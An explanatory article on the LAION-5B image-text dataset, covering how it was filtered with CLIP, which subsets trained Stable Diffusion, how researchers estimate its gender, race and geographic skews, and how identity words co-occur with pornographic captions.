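# The LAION-5B image dataset: demographic skew, unsafe content and their effects on image generators

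## How LAION-5B was made and which image generators learned from it

LAION-5B is a public list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a short text that came with the image. LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network), a German non-profit, released it in March 2022. It was then the largest open collection of its kind, and it supplied the training data for Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions. Outsiders can examine LAION-5B, unlike private collections of similar size. Researchers have used it to count who appears in the pictures, see which words go with which people, search for illegal and private material, and work out how much of this reappears in the images that trained models produce.

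The project began because companies kept the training data for their image-text models private. In January 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that matches pictures with texts, but not the 400 million image-text pairs used to train it. Google trained a similar model, BASIC, on 6.6 billion pairs, also private. The largest public collection had about 100 million images. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (*LAION-5B*, 2022) wanted researchers outside a handful of companies to be able to train and study such models. Christoph Schuhmann, who founded LAION in 2021, was a high-school teacher, according to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026). Unpaid volunteers built the dataset. The work was sponsored by Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data, and Stability AI, which later released Stable Diffusion.

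### From web pages to image-caption pairs

The raw material came from Common Crawl, an organisation that has copied large parts of the public web since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot about once a month. A snapshot from the early 2020s covered around 3 billion pages. LAION's volunteers searched the files that come with each snapshot for image tags, the code that makes a browser show a picture from a given address. They kept the tags that had alt-text, which a web page provides in case the browser cannot show the image. Screen readers also read alt-text aloud for blind users, and search engines use it to index the image.

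LAION used each image's alt-text as its caption. Alt-text is often a product name, a string of search keywords or a headline, and hardly anyone writes it to teach a machine what a picture shows. One caption in the English part reads "BMW-M2-M-Performance-Dekor-Long-Beach-Blue-05". So when later studies find that a word is associated with a certain kind of person, they are measuring how web publishers label pictures, which is not quite the same as how people describe them.

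Next, a language detector sorted the texts into English, another language, or no clear language. About 300 small rented computers then downloaded the pictures, each processing 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. The team shuffled the links to avoid flooding any single website with requests (Beaumont 2022, *LAION-5B*). The software threw out captions of fewer than five characters, image files under 5 kilobytes, repeated addresses, and pictures so large they might crash the program.

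LAION then ran the remaining image-text pairs through CLIP, and most of the filtering happened at this step. CLIP has two neural networks, one for images and one for texts, and each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the version that LAION used). OpenAI had trained the networks together so that the vectors would point in similar directions for a picture and its own text, but not for a picture and another picture's text. The usual measure of this similarity in direction is cosine similarity, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors number by number, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the lengths of both vectors. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

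In a simplified example with three numbers per vector instead of 512, a photograph of a dog has the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), the caption "dog in the snow" has (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the caption "free shipping" has (0, 0.28, 0.96). All three vectors have length 1, so there is no need to divide by their lengths. The dog caption scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the shipping caption scores 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.224.

LAION computed this number, the CLIP score, for every candidate. The maximum score is 1. LAION dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs that scored below 0.26, using a multilingual version of CLIP to score the latter. In the example, it would keep the dog caption and drop the shipping caption. According to Beaumont, people chose the cut-offs by looking at test results and picking the values that seemed right. These low cut-offs removed about 90% of the candidates, reducing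 them from more than 50 billion to just under 6 billion. The selection therefore depended on CLIP, whose training data is secret, and Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledged that this introduces a bias that nobody can easily assess. LAION also used CLIP vectors to screen out illegal images, but some were later found to have got through.

The team did this filtering between September 2021 and January 2022. (LAION (2024) later gave September 2022 as the end date of the underlying web data, which cannot be right for a list that came out in March of that year.)

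The result has three parts.

| Part | Pairs | Average caption length | Share that LAION's software flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en (English) | 2.32 billion | 67 characters | 2.9% |
| LAION-2B-multi (other languages) | 2.26 billion | 52 characters | 3.3% |
| No clear language | 1.27 billion | 46 characters | 3% |

The multilingual part covers more than 100 languages, but unevenly. Russian is the most common at 10.6%, followed by French (7.4%), German and Spanish (6.6% each), Chinese (6.3%) and Japanese (5.7%), then Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Polish and Norwegian. These eleven include no South Asian or African language, and no Arabic, so the wider range of languages adds less geographic diversity than one might hope. The part without a clear language contains mostly names of products, places and people, but also some text that the language detector misclassified, such as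 an English headline about a pop singer's break-up.

For each pair, LAION published the image's web address, caption, width, height and CLIP score, plus the language for pairs in the multilingual part. It also published automatic estimates of the probability that the image has a watermark and the probability that it is sexually explicit (p_unsafe). By default, LAION counted an image as unsafe if its p_unsafe was above 0.5. It tagged these images but left most of them in the dataset so that each user could decide whether to use them.

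None of these columns records anything about the people in the pictures, such as their age, gender or ethnicity. Anyone who wants such figures has to infer them from faces or captions, which introduces errors.

### Links that die

LAION distributes the web addresses and captions of images. The images stay on the websites where Common Crawl found them, so anyone who wants to train a model on them has to download them. Schuhmann and colleagues estimated that ten machines could download them all in a week with LAION's free software. They also warned that they could not guarantee the images would remain available, and that the collection was too big for them to archive.

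Each team's copy therefore depends on when it downloaded the images, and the copies now differ greatly from the original. In the experiments for *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023), about 10% of the links were dead. For *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026), Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar drew 1,004,277 links at random from the cleaned version of the dataset and obtained 464,161 images, or 46%. The rate was 45% for English links and 47% for multilingual ones. The two studies used different samples, and the later one also checked each file against a fingerprint of the original. Some of its missing 54% may be images that had changed or that servers refused to send. Even so, it seems that fewer than half of the images are still easy to download.

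This affects everything researchers have since measured, because a study from 2026 examines only the pictures that are still online, while Stable Diffusion learned from those available in 2022. The difference is harmless if images disappear evenly. But if, say, shops delete old product photographs faster than newspapers delete portraits of politicians, the mix of people has shifted, and no one can go back to check.

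The file behind a working link can also change. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) points out that this makes exact reproduction impossible and allows data poisoning, in which someone replaces the picture at an address to influence future models. In early 2023 LAION computed digital fingerprints of the images, which let downloaders reject files that no longer match.

LAION ran a public search page where anyone could look for pictures in the dataset by text or by example image. LAION told people who wanted their image removed to ask the hosting website to delete it. Because the dataset contains links to images, a deleted image would no longer be available through it. Deletion does not affect copies that someone has already downloaded or models that have already learned from them.

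### How a diffusion model learns from captions

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which means it learns to remove noise. For each picture and caption, training works roughly as follows.

1. An encoder compresses the picture. In Stable Diffusion an image of 512 × 512 pixels, which takes 786,432 numbers to store, becomes a grid of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers.
2. The training program mixes random noise into this grid, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that almost nothing of the picture is left.
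3. A text encoder turns the caption into vectors.
4. A large neural network receives the noisy grid and the caption vectors and predicts the noise.
5. The program compares the prediction with the noise that it really added, and adjusts the network slightly to make the error smaller.

Training minimises the average of ‖ε − ε̂(z, t, c)‖², where ε is the added noise, z the noisy grid, t the amount of noise, c the caption vectors and ε̂ the network's prediction. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise and a user's prompt, subtracts a little of the predicted noise, and repeats this dozens of times. A decoder then turns the cleaned grid into pixels.

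The caption helps the network make its prediction, especially when the grid is nearly all noise. If most training pictures with "nurse" in the caption showed women, a prediction that leaned towards a woman's face would have a smaller error on average, so training would push the network that way, even if nobody had labelled anyone's gender. This is why we can expect skews in the data to reach the output, though we cannot tell from the mechanism alone how strongly they do.

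One refinement deserves a mention because it can make output more one-sided than the data. In the later stages of training, the developers left out the caption for 10% of the examples, so that the network also learned to predict noise without any text. When generating, the software computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

final prediction = without text + w × (with text − without text)

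The factor w is called the guidance scale, and 7.5 is a common setting. A high value makes pictures follow the prompt more closely. In principle, it also exaggerates whatever else the network links with the prompt's words.

### The subsets and text encoders of Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion's developers trained every version on subsets of LAION-5B, never the whole dataset, and were unusually open about which subsets they used. The details of versions 1.1 to 1.4 come from the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* by CompVis, the German research group that developed the model, and those of version 2.0 come from Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*. AlphaNeural hosts a copy of the version 1.5 model card, and GitLink hosts a copy of the version 2.1 release notes.

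| Version | Starting point | LAION data and number of training steps | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | scratch | LAION-2B-en (237,000), then laion-high-resolution (194,000) | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | laion-improved-aesthetics (515,000) | same |
| 1.3 | 1.2 | laion-improved-aesthetics (195,000) | same |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | laion-aesthetics v2 5+ (225,000) | same |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | laion-aesthetics v2 5+ (595,000) | same |
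| 2.0 | scratch | subset of LAION-5B with a p_unsafe limit of 0.1 and an aesthetic score of at least 4.5 (550,000 at low resolution, 850,000 at higher) | OpenCLIP ViT-H |
| 2.1 | 2.0 | LAION-5B with a looser filter for explicit images | OpenCLIP ViT-H |

"Aesthetics" refers to an automatic score that estimates how much people would like a picture. For laion-improved-aesthetics, the developers selected English image-text pairs with a score above 5, an original image size of at least 512 × 512 pixels and an estimated watermark probability below 0.5.

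Each training step used 2,048 images, so the 237,000 steps on LAION-2B-en covered at most about 485 million different images, roughly a fifth of the English part. About 63% of the 1.17 million steps behind version 1.4 used images with a high aesthetic score, and for version 1.5 the share is 72%. A random sample of LAION-2B-en is therefore a poor baseline for judging the output of version 1.5, because the model mostly did not learn from such images, at least in the later and longer part of its training.

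CompVis describe the training data as LAION-2B-en and subsets of it, but they also describe laion-high-resolution, used in the high-resolution stage, as 170 million examples from LAION-5B. Beaumont counted only about 76 million pictures in the English part that were larger than 1,024 pixels on both sides. More than half of the high-resolution subset therefore probably had captions in other languages or in no language the detector recognised.

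The text encoder makes it even harder to trace a bias to its source. The developers of Stable Diffusion 1 used OpenAI's encoder and kept it fixed, so training on LAION did not change how it represents words. Its associations with words such as "doctor" or "beautiful" come from OpenAI's private set of 400 million image-text pairs. If version 1.5 draws doctors as men, the cause may be the LAION images, the encoder or both, and examining LAION-5B alone cannot determine which.

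Version 2 of Stable Diffusion uses an encoder from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that rebuilds CLIP. Stability AI does not name the encoder's training data, but it was probably the English part of LAION-5B, because Schuhmann and colleagues had already used the OpenCLIP software to train smaller models on LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en. Comparing versions 1 and 2 does not isolate the encoder's influence, because Stability AI changed the explicit-content filter and the aesthetic threshold at the same time. OpenAI's private data still affects version 2 indirectly, because OpenAI trained CLIP on that data and LAION used CLIP to select the pairs in LAION-5B.

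Other image generators also learned from LAION's lists. Google used LAION-400M together with private data for Imagen, and Gu and colleagues used LAION-400M for VQ-Diffusion. OpenAI had published a version of its generator GLIDE that could not draw people because pictures of them had been removed from its training data. Clay Mullis, a LAION contributor, continued training this version on LAION data, including about 25 million pairs from LAION-2B, and it began to produce images of people. This shows, if crudely, that the content of the training pairs carries over into the generated images, but not whether its proportions do too.

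### Warnings, withdrawal and continued use

Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended that LAION-5B be used only for academic research, and advised against deploying models without careful study of their behaviour and possible biases. In the datasheet, a standard questionnaire at the end of their paper, they wrote that putting a model into production with the data as it stands is "neither safe nor responsible".

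The advice was not binding. LAION released its list under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use, and one of its sponsors was a company about to release an image generator. CompVis, one of that generator's developers, also warned that the dataset contains adult material, that the model is unfit for products without further safety measures, and that white and western cultures are often the default in its output. CompVis gave no measurements of this cultural bias, but the warning shows that the people who trained the model had noticed it before most outside studies appeared.

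| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2021 | LAION releases LAION-400M, with about 400 million pairs |
| 31 March 2022 | LAION releases LAION-5B |
| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion becomes available to the public |
| 24 November 2022 | Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion 2.0 |
| 19 December 2023 | LAION withdraws its datasets |
| 30 August 2024 | LAION releases a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs |

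LAION (2023) took the datasets down after Stanford researchers reported links to suspected child sexual abuse material, but this did not remove copies that others had already made. Eight months later, LAION was still urging laboratories that held the old version to switch to its replacement, Re-LAION-5B, or to delete from their copies whatever the replacement leaves out. Re-LAION-5B contains no new links. It comes in a "research" edition and a stricter "research-safe" edition, and users have to identify themselves to get either.

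Researchers still train image generators on LAION data. For *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues selected 19 million large, good-looking images from the English research-safe edition, replaced every alt-text with a four-sentence description from a captioning model, and used the images to further train two open models, Stable Diffusion 2 and PixArt-Σ. If replacing captions this way becomes common, studies of LAION's original captions will be less useful for understanding the resulting models, because a captioning model will have written the text that accompanies each person.

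Download figures suggest steady but modest interest. LAION's Hugging Face page for the English research-safe edition showed 4,269 downloads in one month, while a LAION overview of the collection gave about 12,100 for the same edition at another time. The page also lists 33 models trained on the data. The list mixes models trained on the original and cleaned editions, because the address of the original English part now leads to this page. Some of the models date from 2023, before the cleaned edition existed.

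Much less is known about the training data of commercial image generators. Stability AI named the LAION subsets it used for Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, but for Stable Diffusion 3.5, released in 2024, it disclosed only "a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* suggests that the scrutiny of LAION may have made developers more cautious about disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores large AI developers every year and not only those that make image generators, lists training data among the subjects on which companies reveal least. Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 are old by the standards of 2026, but they remain the best-known image generators whose output outsiders can compare with a published list of the training data.

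## Counting the people in the pictures with automatic classifiers

LAION's list does not record who appears in its pictures, and there are too many pictures for people to look through, so researchers use software. One program finds the faces or bodies in an image, and another labels each with a gender, a race and sometimes an age, based only on appearance. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues did this for a random sample of the cleaned LAION-5B. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, did it for every person they could find in LAION's older and smaller list.

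Both groups found more men than women, and far more White people than members of any other group. But their estimates of the male share range from about 55% to over 70%, and most of that spread probably comes from the software.

### A sample of 79,902 faces

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues ran a face detector on the 464,161 images they had obtained from their million links, about half of them from the English part and half from the multilingual part. They discarded faces smaller than 48 × 48 pixels, which show too little detail to classify. This left 37,331 faces from the English part and 42,571 from the multilingual part.

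They then labelled each face with two tools, FairFace and DeepFace. A pattern that appears with both is less likely to be a quirk of one of them. FairFace is a classifier trained on faces balanced by race, gender and age, and DeepFace is a widely used free software package. Their categories did not quite match, so the team merged FairFace's East Asian and Southeast Asian groups and sorted DeepFace's ages into FairFace's nine age bands.

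| | FairFace | DeepFace |
|---|---|---|
| Share of faces labelled male | 57 to 61% | over 70% |
| Share labelled White | 50 to 60% | 50 to 60% |
| Where ages concentrate | 20 to 39, more in the twenties | 20 to 39, more in the thirties |
| Published accuracy for gender | 94% | 97.44% |
| Published accuracy for race | 93.7% for White people, 75.4% for others | 68% |
| Published accuracy for age | right age band for 60% of faces | off by 4.65 years on average |

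The accuracy figures come from different test collections, so they do not show which tool is better.

Both tools put the shares of Black, Indian and Latino people well below one sixth, the share each of the six racial groups would have if all were equal. FairFace found more Middle Eastern and fewer Asian faces than DeepFace did, so this sample is not a reliable basis for ranking the smaller groups.

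Age and gender are linked. Women are over-represented among the young and men among the older, with the switch at about 30 by FairFace's labels and 40 by DeepFace's. To measure such links the team used Ducher's Z, which compares how often two labels occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. For pairs that are more common than expected,

Z = (p_both − p_a × p_b) / (min(p_a, p_b) − p_a × p_b),

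where p_a and p_b are the shares of faces with each label and p_both is the share with both. The denominator is the largest excess possible, so Z is 0 for unrelated labels and 1 when they overlap as much as they can. A similar formula for pairs that are rarer than expected goes down to −1.

For women aged 20 to 29, Z was 0.35. Suppose, for example, that women were 40% of all faces and people in their twenties were 30%. Women in their twenties would be 12% of all faces if gender and age were unrelated, and 30% at most. A Z of 0.35 puts their share 35% of the way from 12% to 30%, at 18.3%. Women would then be 61% of the people in their twenties, even though most faces overall were male.

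Race and gender are linked less consistently. Both tools found fewer Middle Eastern women than expected (Z was −0.32 with FairFace), but DeepFace found a shortage of Black women and FairFace a slight excess. The team drew 1,000 new samples from the same faces, and the main Z values hardly changed. This rules out chance, but the software could still be making the same mistake every time.

The multilingual part of the dataset is only slightly more racially mixed than the English part. The people in it are also a little older, and the male majority is even larger. Its most common languages are mostly European, which may partly explain why the racial mix differs so little.

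### Every person in LAION-400M

Girrbach and colleagues used a September 2022 copy of LAION-400M that contains 90.7% of the original pairs, so dead links are a much smaller problem here. A detector drew a box around each person it found, about 277 million in all. The team dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size software did not reliably match human judgements of gender. This left 199,931,986 boxes in 107,545,236 images. In a manual check of 200 images, the detector was right on 82.5%, drew a box around something that was not a person in 10%, and missed somebody in 7.5%.

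The team could not use an ordinary face classifier, since many boxes show a back, a blurred figure or two people at once. They trained their own:

1. They gave three million boxes to three vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Each model had to choose between male, female, mixed (people of both genders in the box) and unclear.
2. They kept boxes on which all three models agreed and picked 25,000 for each answer. "Mixed" was so rare that they also accepted some boxes on which only two models agreed.
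3. They trained a smaller and faster classifier on these 100,000 examples and ran it on all 200 million boxes.

The classifier labelled 97.2% of a held-out set correctly. That figure overstates its accuracy, because several models had already agreed on nearly all of the test examples, so they were probably easy. The classifier scored 95% and 90% on two outside collections with human labels. The team suspects that some of the human labels in the second collection are wrong.

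For race, they searched for captions containing a country or ethnic term that they had tied to one of seven categories, such as "India" for South Asian, and took a million boxes per category from the matching images. They used a box for training only if all three models agreed on a category and that category also matched the caption. This happened for 33.5% of the candidates for Black and 2.7% of those for Latino. Part of the gap must come from captions, since a picture from Mexico may show tourists. But the classifier's Latino examples were also limited to the few people whom all three models labelled Latino, so it may well miss others.

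Two people then labelled 648 of the boxes by hand. The classifier never confused men with women, and all the disagreements about gender were over which boxes were unclear or mixed. The team measured agreement on race with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two labellers agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.638 between the classifier and a human, and 0.654 between the two humans. The classifier therefore labels race about as well as a second person would, but two people often give different labels to the same picture.

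The classifier labelled about 42% of the boxes male, 35% female and the other 23% mixed or unclear. It labelled about 28% White, roughly four times the share labelled Black, the next largest group. More than half the boxes had no clear race. Only 17% of the images showed both men and women.

Girrbach and colleagues ran the same software on CC12M, a collection of 12 million image-text pairs that Google gathered from the web, and found proportions similar to LAION's, with a somewhat larger share of people labeled White.

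### Why the two counts look different

FairFace and DeepFace have no "unclear" option, so their results are best compared with percentages of the people who received a label. The overall figures of 42% men and 28% White are much lower than those from the face sample because they also count people without a label. Men make up 42 / (42 + 35) = 55% of boxes labelled male or female. Fewer than half of all boxes have a racial label, so White people make up at least 28 / 50 = 56% of those that do. Both percentages are close to FairFace's.

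This assumes that the unclear boxes resemble the others, which may be wrong. In tests, the race classifier labeled White people "unclear" more often than other people, so the team concluded that the true White share is probably even higher. However, the classifier's scores for "Black" and "unclear" tend to rise and fall together, which could mean that it undercounts Black people too.

The missing labels matter less for gender. Even if all of the mixed and unclear boxes showed men, the male share would be 65%, still below DeepFace's figure. This makes DeepFace's result for LAION-5B look doubtful but does not refute it, because LAION-400M is a different dataset.

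The studies also differ in that one counts bodies and the other counts faces, so people whose faces aren't visible can be included only in the first. Clothing shops often crop the head out of their photographs. If they do so more often for women's clothes, counting bodies would give a lower male share than counting faces, though neither team tested this.

### What the margin of error covers

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues give a margin of error of ±0.51 percentage points for their shares. It comes from the usual formula for a random sample,

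margin = z × √(p(1 − p) / n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, p = 0.5 as the worst case and n = 37,331, the number of faces in the English sample. This gives 1.96 × √(0.25 / 37,331) = 0.0051.

The margin covers the luck of the draw. If the team drew another random million links and did everything else in the same way, the new shares would probably be within about half a point of the true result for that procedure. (The real sampling error is a little larger, because the formula treats every face as a separate draw, while a photograph of a football team adds eleven faces of the same gender at once.)

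Other errors are far larger than the sampling error. FairFace and DeepFace differ by around ten points, about twenty times the margin of sampling error, and none of that difference can come from sampling because both classifiers labelled the same faces.

Dead links can also skew the count. If 57% of the faces were male in the 46% of pictures that the team could download, but only 50% were male in the rest, the male share for the whole list would be 0.46 × 57 + 0.54 × 50 = 53%, four points lower.

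Discarding small faces also excludes many spectators, passers-by and people in large group photographs, which could push the shares in either direction.

### Correcting for wrong labels

When the error rates of a classifier are known, there is a standard way to correct its counts. Let m be the true male share, t the fraction of men whom the tool labels male, and f the fraction of women whom it wrongly labels male. Then

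observed share = m × t + (1 − m) × f,

and solving for m gives

m = (observed share − f) / (t − f).

Specialists in counting with classifiers call this formula the adjusted count (*A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods*, 2021). Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

FairFace's published accuracy for gender is 94%. If that holds for both sexes, t is 0.94 and f is 0.06, and an observed share of 57% implies a true share of (0.57 − 0.06) / (0.94 − 0.06) = 58%. An observed 61% implies 62.5%. The correction slightly increases the imbalance, because equal error rates move the observed share towards one half.

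For the same reason, equal error rates cannot explain DeepFace's result. If the true share of men were 58% and DeepFace mislabelled men and women equally often, it would report less than 58%. To report 70%, it must mislabel women much more often than men, unless the true share is that high and FairFace is wrong. For example, DeepFace would report 70% if it labelled 98% of men and 68% of women correctly (0.58 × 0.98 + 0.42 × 0.32 ≈ 0.70).

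Those invented rates amount to an overall accuracy of 85%. That is well below the 97.44% that DeepFace's developers report, but DeepFace did even worse in an independent comparison, *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026). It classified gender correctly for 81.46% of the portraits in the Chicago Face Database, a standard research collection, compared with 97.04% for FairFace. The gap was about the same on 40,000 computer-generated faces.

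These figures combine both sexes, so they do not show that DeepFace fails more with women, but earlier research makes it likely. *GBDF* (2022) describes a research consensus that face-analysis software is less accurate for women. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) cites an MIT Media Lab study in which commercial products did worst with dark-skinned women. Together with the 55% from LAION-400M, these findings suggest that the true male share is between the mid-fifties and the low sixties. Hand-labelling a few thousand LAION faces would probably settle the question, and Dominguez-Catena and colleagues say that their results need such a check.

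Correcting the racial shares in the same way leaves more uncertainty. FairFace labels 93.7% of White people and 75.4% of others correctly, but the published figures do not include how many of the mislabelled others are labelled White. For an observed White share of 55%, the true share is 0.55 / 0.937 = 59% if none of them are, and (0.55 − 0.246) / (0.937 − 0.246) = 44% if all of them are. It is therefore safe to say that White people are the largest group by a wide margin, but less certain that they are the majority.

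The correction can fail for small groups. If a tool labels 2% of faces Latino but is known to give that label to 3% of people who are not Latino, the formula returns a negative share. The tool's mistakes could then account for every face it labeled Latino. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out the same problem for rare diseases.

### Where the pictures come from

Some captions name a place, so researchers can study the dataset's geography without classifying anyone's face. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) chose 20 common things, such as houses, kitchens, beaches, cars and flags, and collected up to a million captions for each from the English part of Re-LAION-5B. A language model picked out the place names, a program looked up similar names in a geographical database, and the language model chose the country. This takes some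 judgement, because "Cambridge" can be in England or Massachusetts, and "Buffalo" can be an animal. On 5,000 LAION captions the team labelled by hand, 91% of the countries the system named were right, and it found 93% of those it should have found. Another classifier removed pictures that did not show the thing in question.

Just 15 countries account for 77.2% of the captions with a location, and the United States and the United Kingdom lead the list.

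| Region | Share of English captions with a location |
|---|---|
| North America | 42.8% |
| Europe | 30.8% |
| Asia | 16.7% |
| Oceania, Africa and South America together | 9.7% |

Asia has nearly 60% of the world's people. A country's share correlates more strongly with its total GDP (0.84, where 1 would be a perfect correlation) than with its population (0.26).

Each region's share depends heavily on the caption language. In Spanish captions, South America's share is 26.4%, though Europe still leads with 40.9%. In Japanese captions, Japan comes first. The multilingual part therefore shows other places only as far as their languages are well represented in it, which fits the finding that its faces are hardly more varied than those in the English part.

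A country can appear often in the captions without having varied pictures. Norway appears more often than Mexico, but its pictures are more alike, with many mountains, views and bridges. Captions that mention Mexico cover more themes, including the police and migrants.

More than half of the English captions (55.1%) give no clue to a location, and the share is 83% for kitchens. A shop in Ohio has little reason to write "United States" under a picture of a kitchen, so the unlocated pictures could come from the United States even more often than the rest. The study also counts houses and cars, and a picture's location doesn't establish where the people in it come from. Still, its results are consistent with the racial counts. Girrbach and colleagues also found a geographical imbalance in LAION-400M, and they argue that this and the large White share together mean Western culture is over-represented.

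### Skewed compared with what?

Calling a dataset skewed implies a standard to compare it with, and for things, researchers can sometimes look up that standard. Basu and colleagues estimated how eight kinds of things, including hotels, roads and islands, are really distributed across countries. They counted a country as under-represented if its share of the captions was less than two thirds of its real share, and as over-represented if it was more than one and a half times its real share. On average, 33.8% of countries were under-represented and 32.4% over-represented. The United States was consistently over-represented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often under-represented.

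Choosing a standard of comparison is harder for people. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues compare each group with an equal share, which makes sense for gender, since men and women each make up about half of humanity. For race, the equal share depends on how the categories are drawn. It is 16.7% with six groups, but would have been 14.3% for the same pictures if the team had kept FairFace's two Asian groups separate. Equal shares make little sense for age, because FairFace's age bands differ in width. The youngest covers ages 0 to 2, and no population has as many children that young as people in their twenties.

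Comparing the dataset with the world population avoids these problems, but nobody has counted the world by the racial categories that these tools use. One could also argue that a dataset from the web should resemble the people who use the web. That would justify some of the imbalance, since rich countries came online earlier and men are a small majority of users worldwide, but not all of it. The number of captions per country correlates only weakly with the number of internet users (0.34), although some mismatch is expected in English captions because most internet users write in other languages.

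The right comparison depends on the purpose. Absolute numbers are the better guide to whether a model has seen enough Black people to draw them well, and 7% of 200 million boxes is still about 14 million. Shares are more useful for judging whom a model will draw when the prompt mentions no race. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues concede that no single mix is best for every use and that perfect balance may not produce the fairest model. Men are overrepresented by any of these standards, since none would put them much above half, but how far the racial shares are off depends heavily on the standard.

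### Objections to reading race and gender from appearance

Some critics object to any use of software to label people's gender from photographs. A photograph shows clothes, hair and facial features, none of which establishes a person's gender. Software that assigns gender from them will misgender some people, and if it has only two gender labels, it will count non-binary people as men or women.

Race labels pose a further problem because the categories are unstable. Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge that race is a social construct without a basis in genetics, and that their seven categories mix skin colour (Black, White) with geography (East Asian) and ethnicity (Latino). They also had to make debatable choices about which countries to search for, such as moving Iran from South Asia, where the United Nations puts it, to the Middle East. Once such labels exist for 200 million people, other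 researchers may treat them as facts, and someone could use the classifiers for surveillance.

The team mainly replies that they measure how people look to others and make no claim about who anyone is. Models learn stereotypes from appearance, so a study of where those stereotypes come from has to record appearance. They report only group statistics, and release the gender and race labels and the classifiers only on request, to researchers who accept their terms. They defend using only two genders by saying that current models hardly ever recognise non-binary people in pictures, and that human labellers chose "non-binary" for less than 1% of the people in one large collection. They accept that their method adds to the erasure of non-binary people.

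Classifying people by appearance makes sense in research on what models learn, since an image generator in training has no access to anyone's identity either. It is harder to justify as a way to count, for example, the Latino people in the dataset, because the classifier counts only people who fit a certain look.

The method is also partly circular, because the three models that produced the training labels were themselves trained on large image collections and may share the stereotypes that the labels are supposed to help uncover. The team noticed that their classifier sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing when the person was mostly hidden. Using three models guards against the quirks of any one of them, but not against biases shared by all three.

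Girrbach and colleagues recommend that future image collections let people describe themselves where possible. That could work for photographs people contribute knowingly, but LAION has no practical way to ask the people in pictures it found on the web.

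## Which groups appear with which words, moods and topics

Two image datasets can contain the same share of women, but one may show them mostly at work and the other mostly in pornography. To look for such differences in LAION's datasets, researchers have studied which groups of people appear with which caption words, themes and facial expressions. Much of this work uses LAION-400M, which came out first and is small enough to process in full.

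### Searches for ordinary words

Soon after LAION-400M appeared, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe typed ordinary words into LAION's public search page for their paper *Multimodal datasets* (2021). "Asian", "Indian", "Nigerian", "Latina" and "Black woman" all brought up images that clearly came from pornographic websites. So did "aunty", "mummy", "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother) and even "big" and "small". Some images showed rape, and others were doctored pictures of female celebrities. The researchers also searched for words such as "CEO", "terrorist", "African" and "European", and judged that the results favoured a Western and possibly white-supremacist view of the world.

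These searches show that the dataset contained such pictures, but not how common they were. The search page ranked pictures by how closely their CLIP vectors matched the query. Even if only one in a thousand pictures of Latina women were pornographic, those pictures would fill the first screen if CLIP placed them closest to the word "Latina". The ranking also depended on associations that CLIP had learned from OpenAI's private data.

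The team recognised this problem and counted captions directly. They took every caption containing "desi" (used for people and things from South Asia), "Latina" or "nun", and checked whether the caption or the web address contained any of seven words, including "porn", "sex" and "hot".

| Word | Captions with the word | Share with a listed term in the caption or address |
|---|---|---|
| desi | 34,516 | 34.1% |
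| Latina | 37,769 | 28.2% |
| nun | 16,766 | 16.4% |

The word list is crude. "Hot" occurs in captions about food, and if the program accepted parts of words, it would have matched every web address containing "photo" or "hotel". There is no comparable figure for a word like "French" or "teacher" to show what is normal. LAION's own software rated 79% of the flagged "desi" pictures as unlikely to be explicit, so either the software missed a lot of pornography or the word list flagged many harmless pictures. Still, if half of the matches were false, about a sixth of the "desi" captions and a seventh of the "Latina" captions would be sexual. LAION had put the figure for the whole dataset below 1%.

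These words are also rare. Fewer than one caption in 10,000 contains "Latina", so a few thousand pornographic pictures can shape what a model learns about the word, because it has few others to learn from.

### Words for sexual identities

*SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern for words that describe sexual orientation. Its main purpose is to give developers a standard way to check how a dataset represents people, with LAION-400M as one of two examples. The researchers ran a topic classifier on captions containing identity terms and listed the most common topics for each term.

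Sexual topics ranked high for several of the terms, even "heterosexuality", whose most frequent topic was "LGBT Porn". People rarely describe a husband and wife as heterosexual in a caption, so the word probably appears mainly on sites that sort their content by sexual orientation, as pornographic sites do. Queer identity terms appeared most often with other queer identity terms, possibly because many of these captions are strings of search keywords.

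Díaz and colleagues call this a toy example and give no error rates for their classifiers, so it is weak evidence of how strong the associations are. They also point out that removing sexual content could remove nearly half of the captions containing certain identity terms. A model trained on the remaining captions would be less likely to sexualise gay people, but far fewer of those captions would mention them. Díaz and colleagues suggest adding other material to restore the balance, or keeping the sexual captions with a tag so that a model can learn to recognise such content without producing it.

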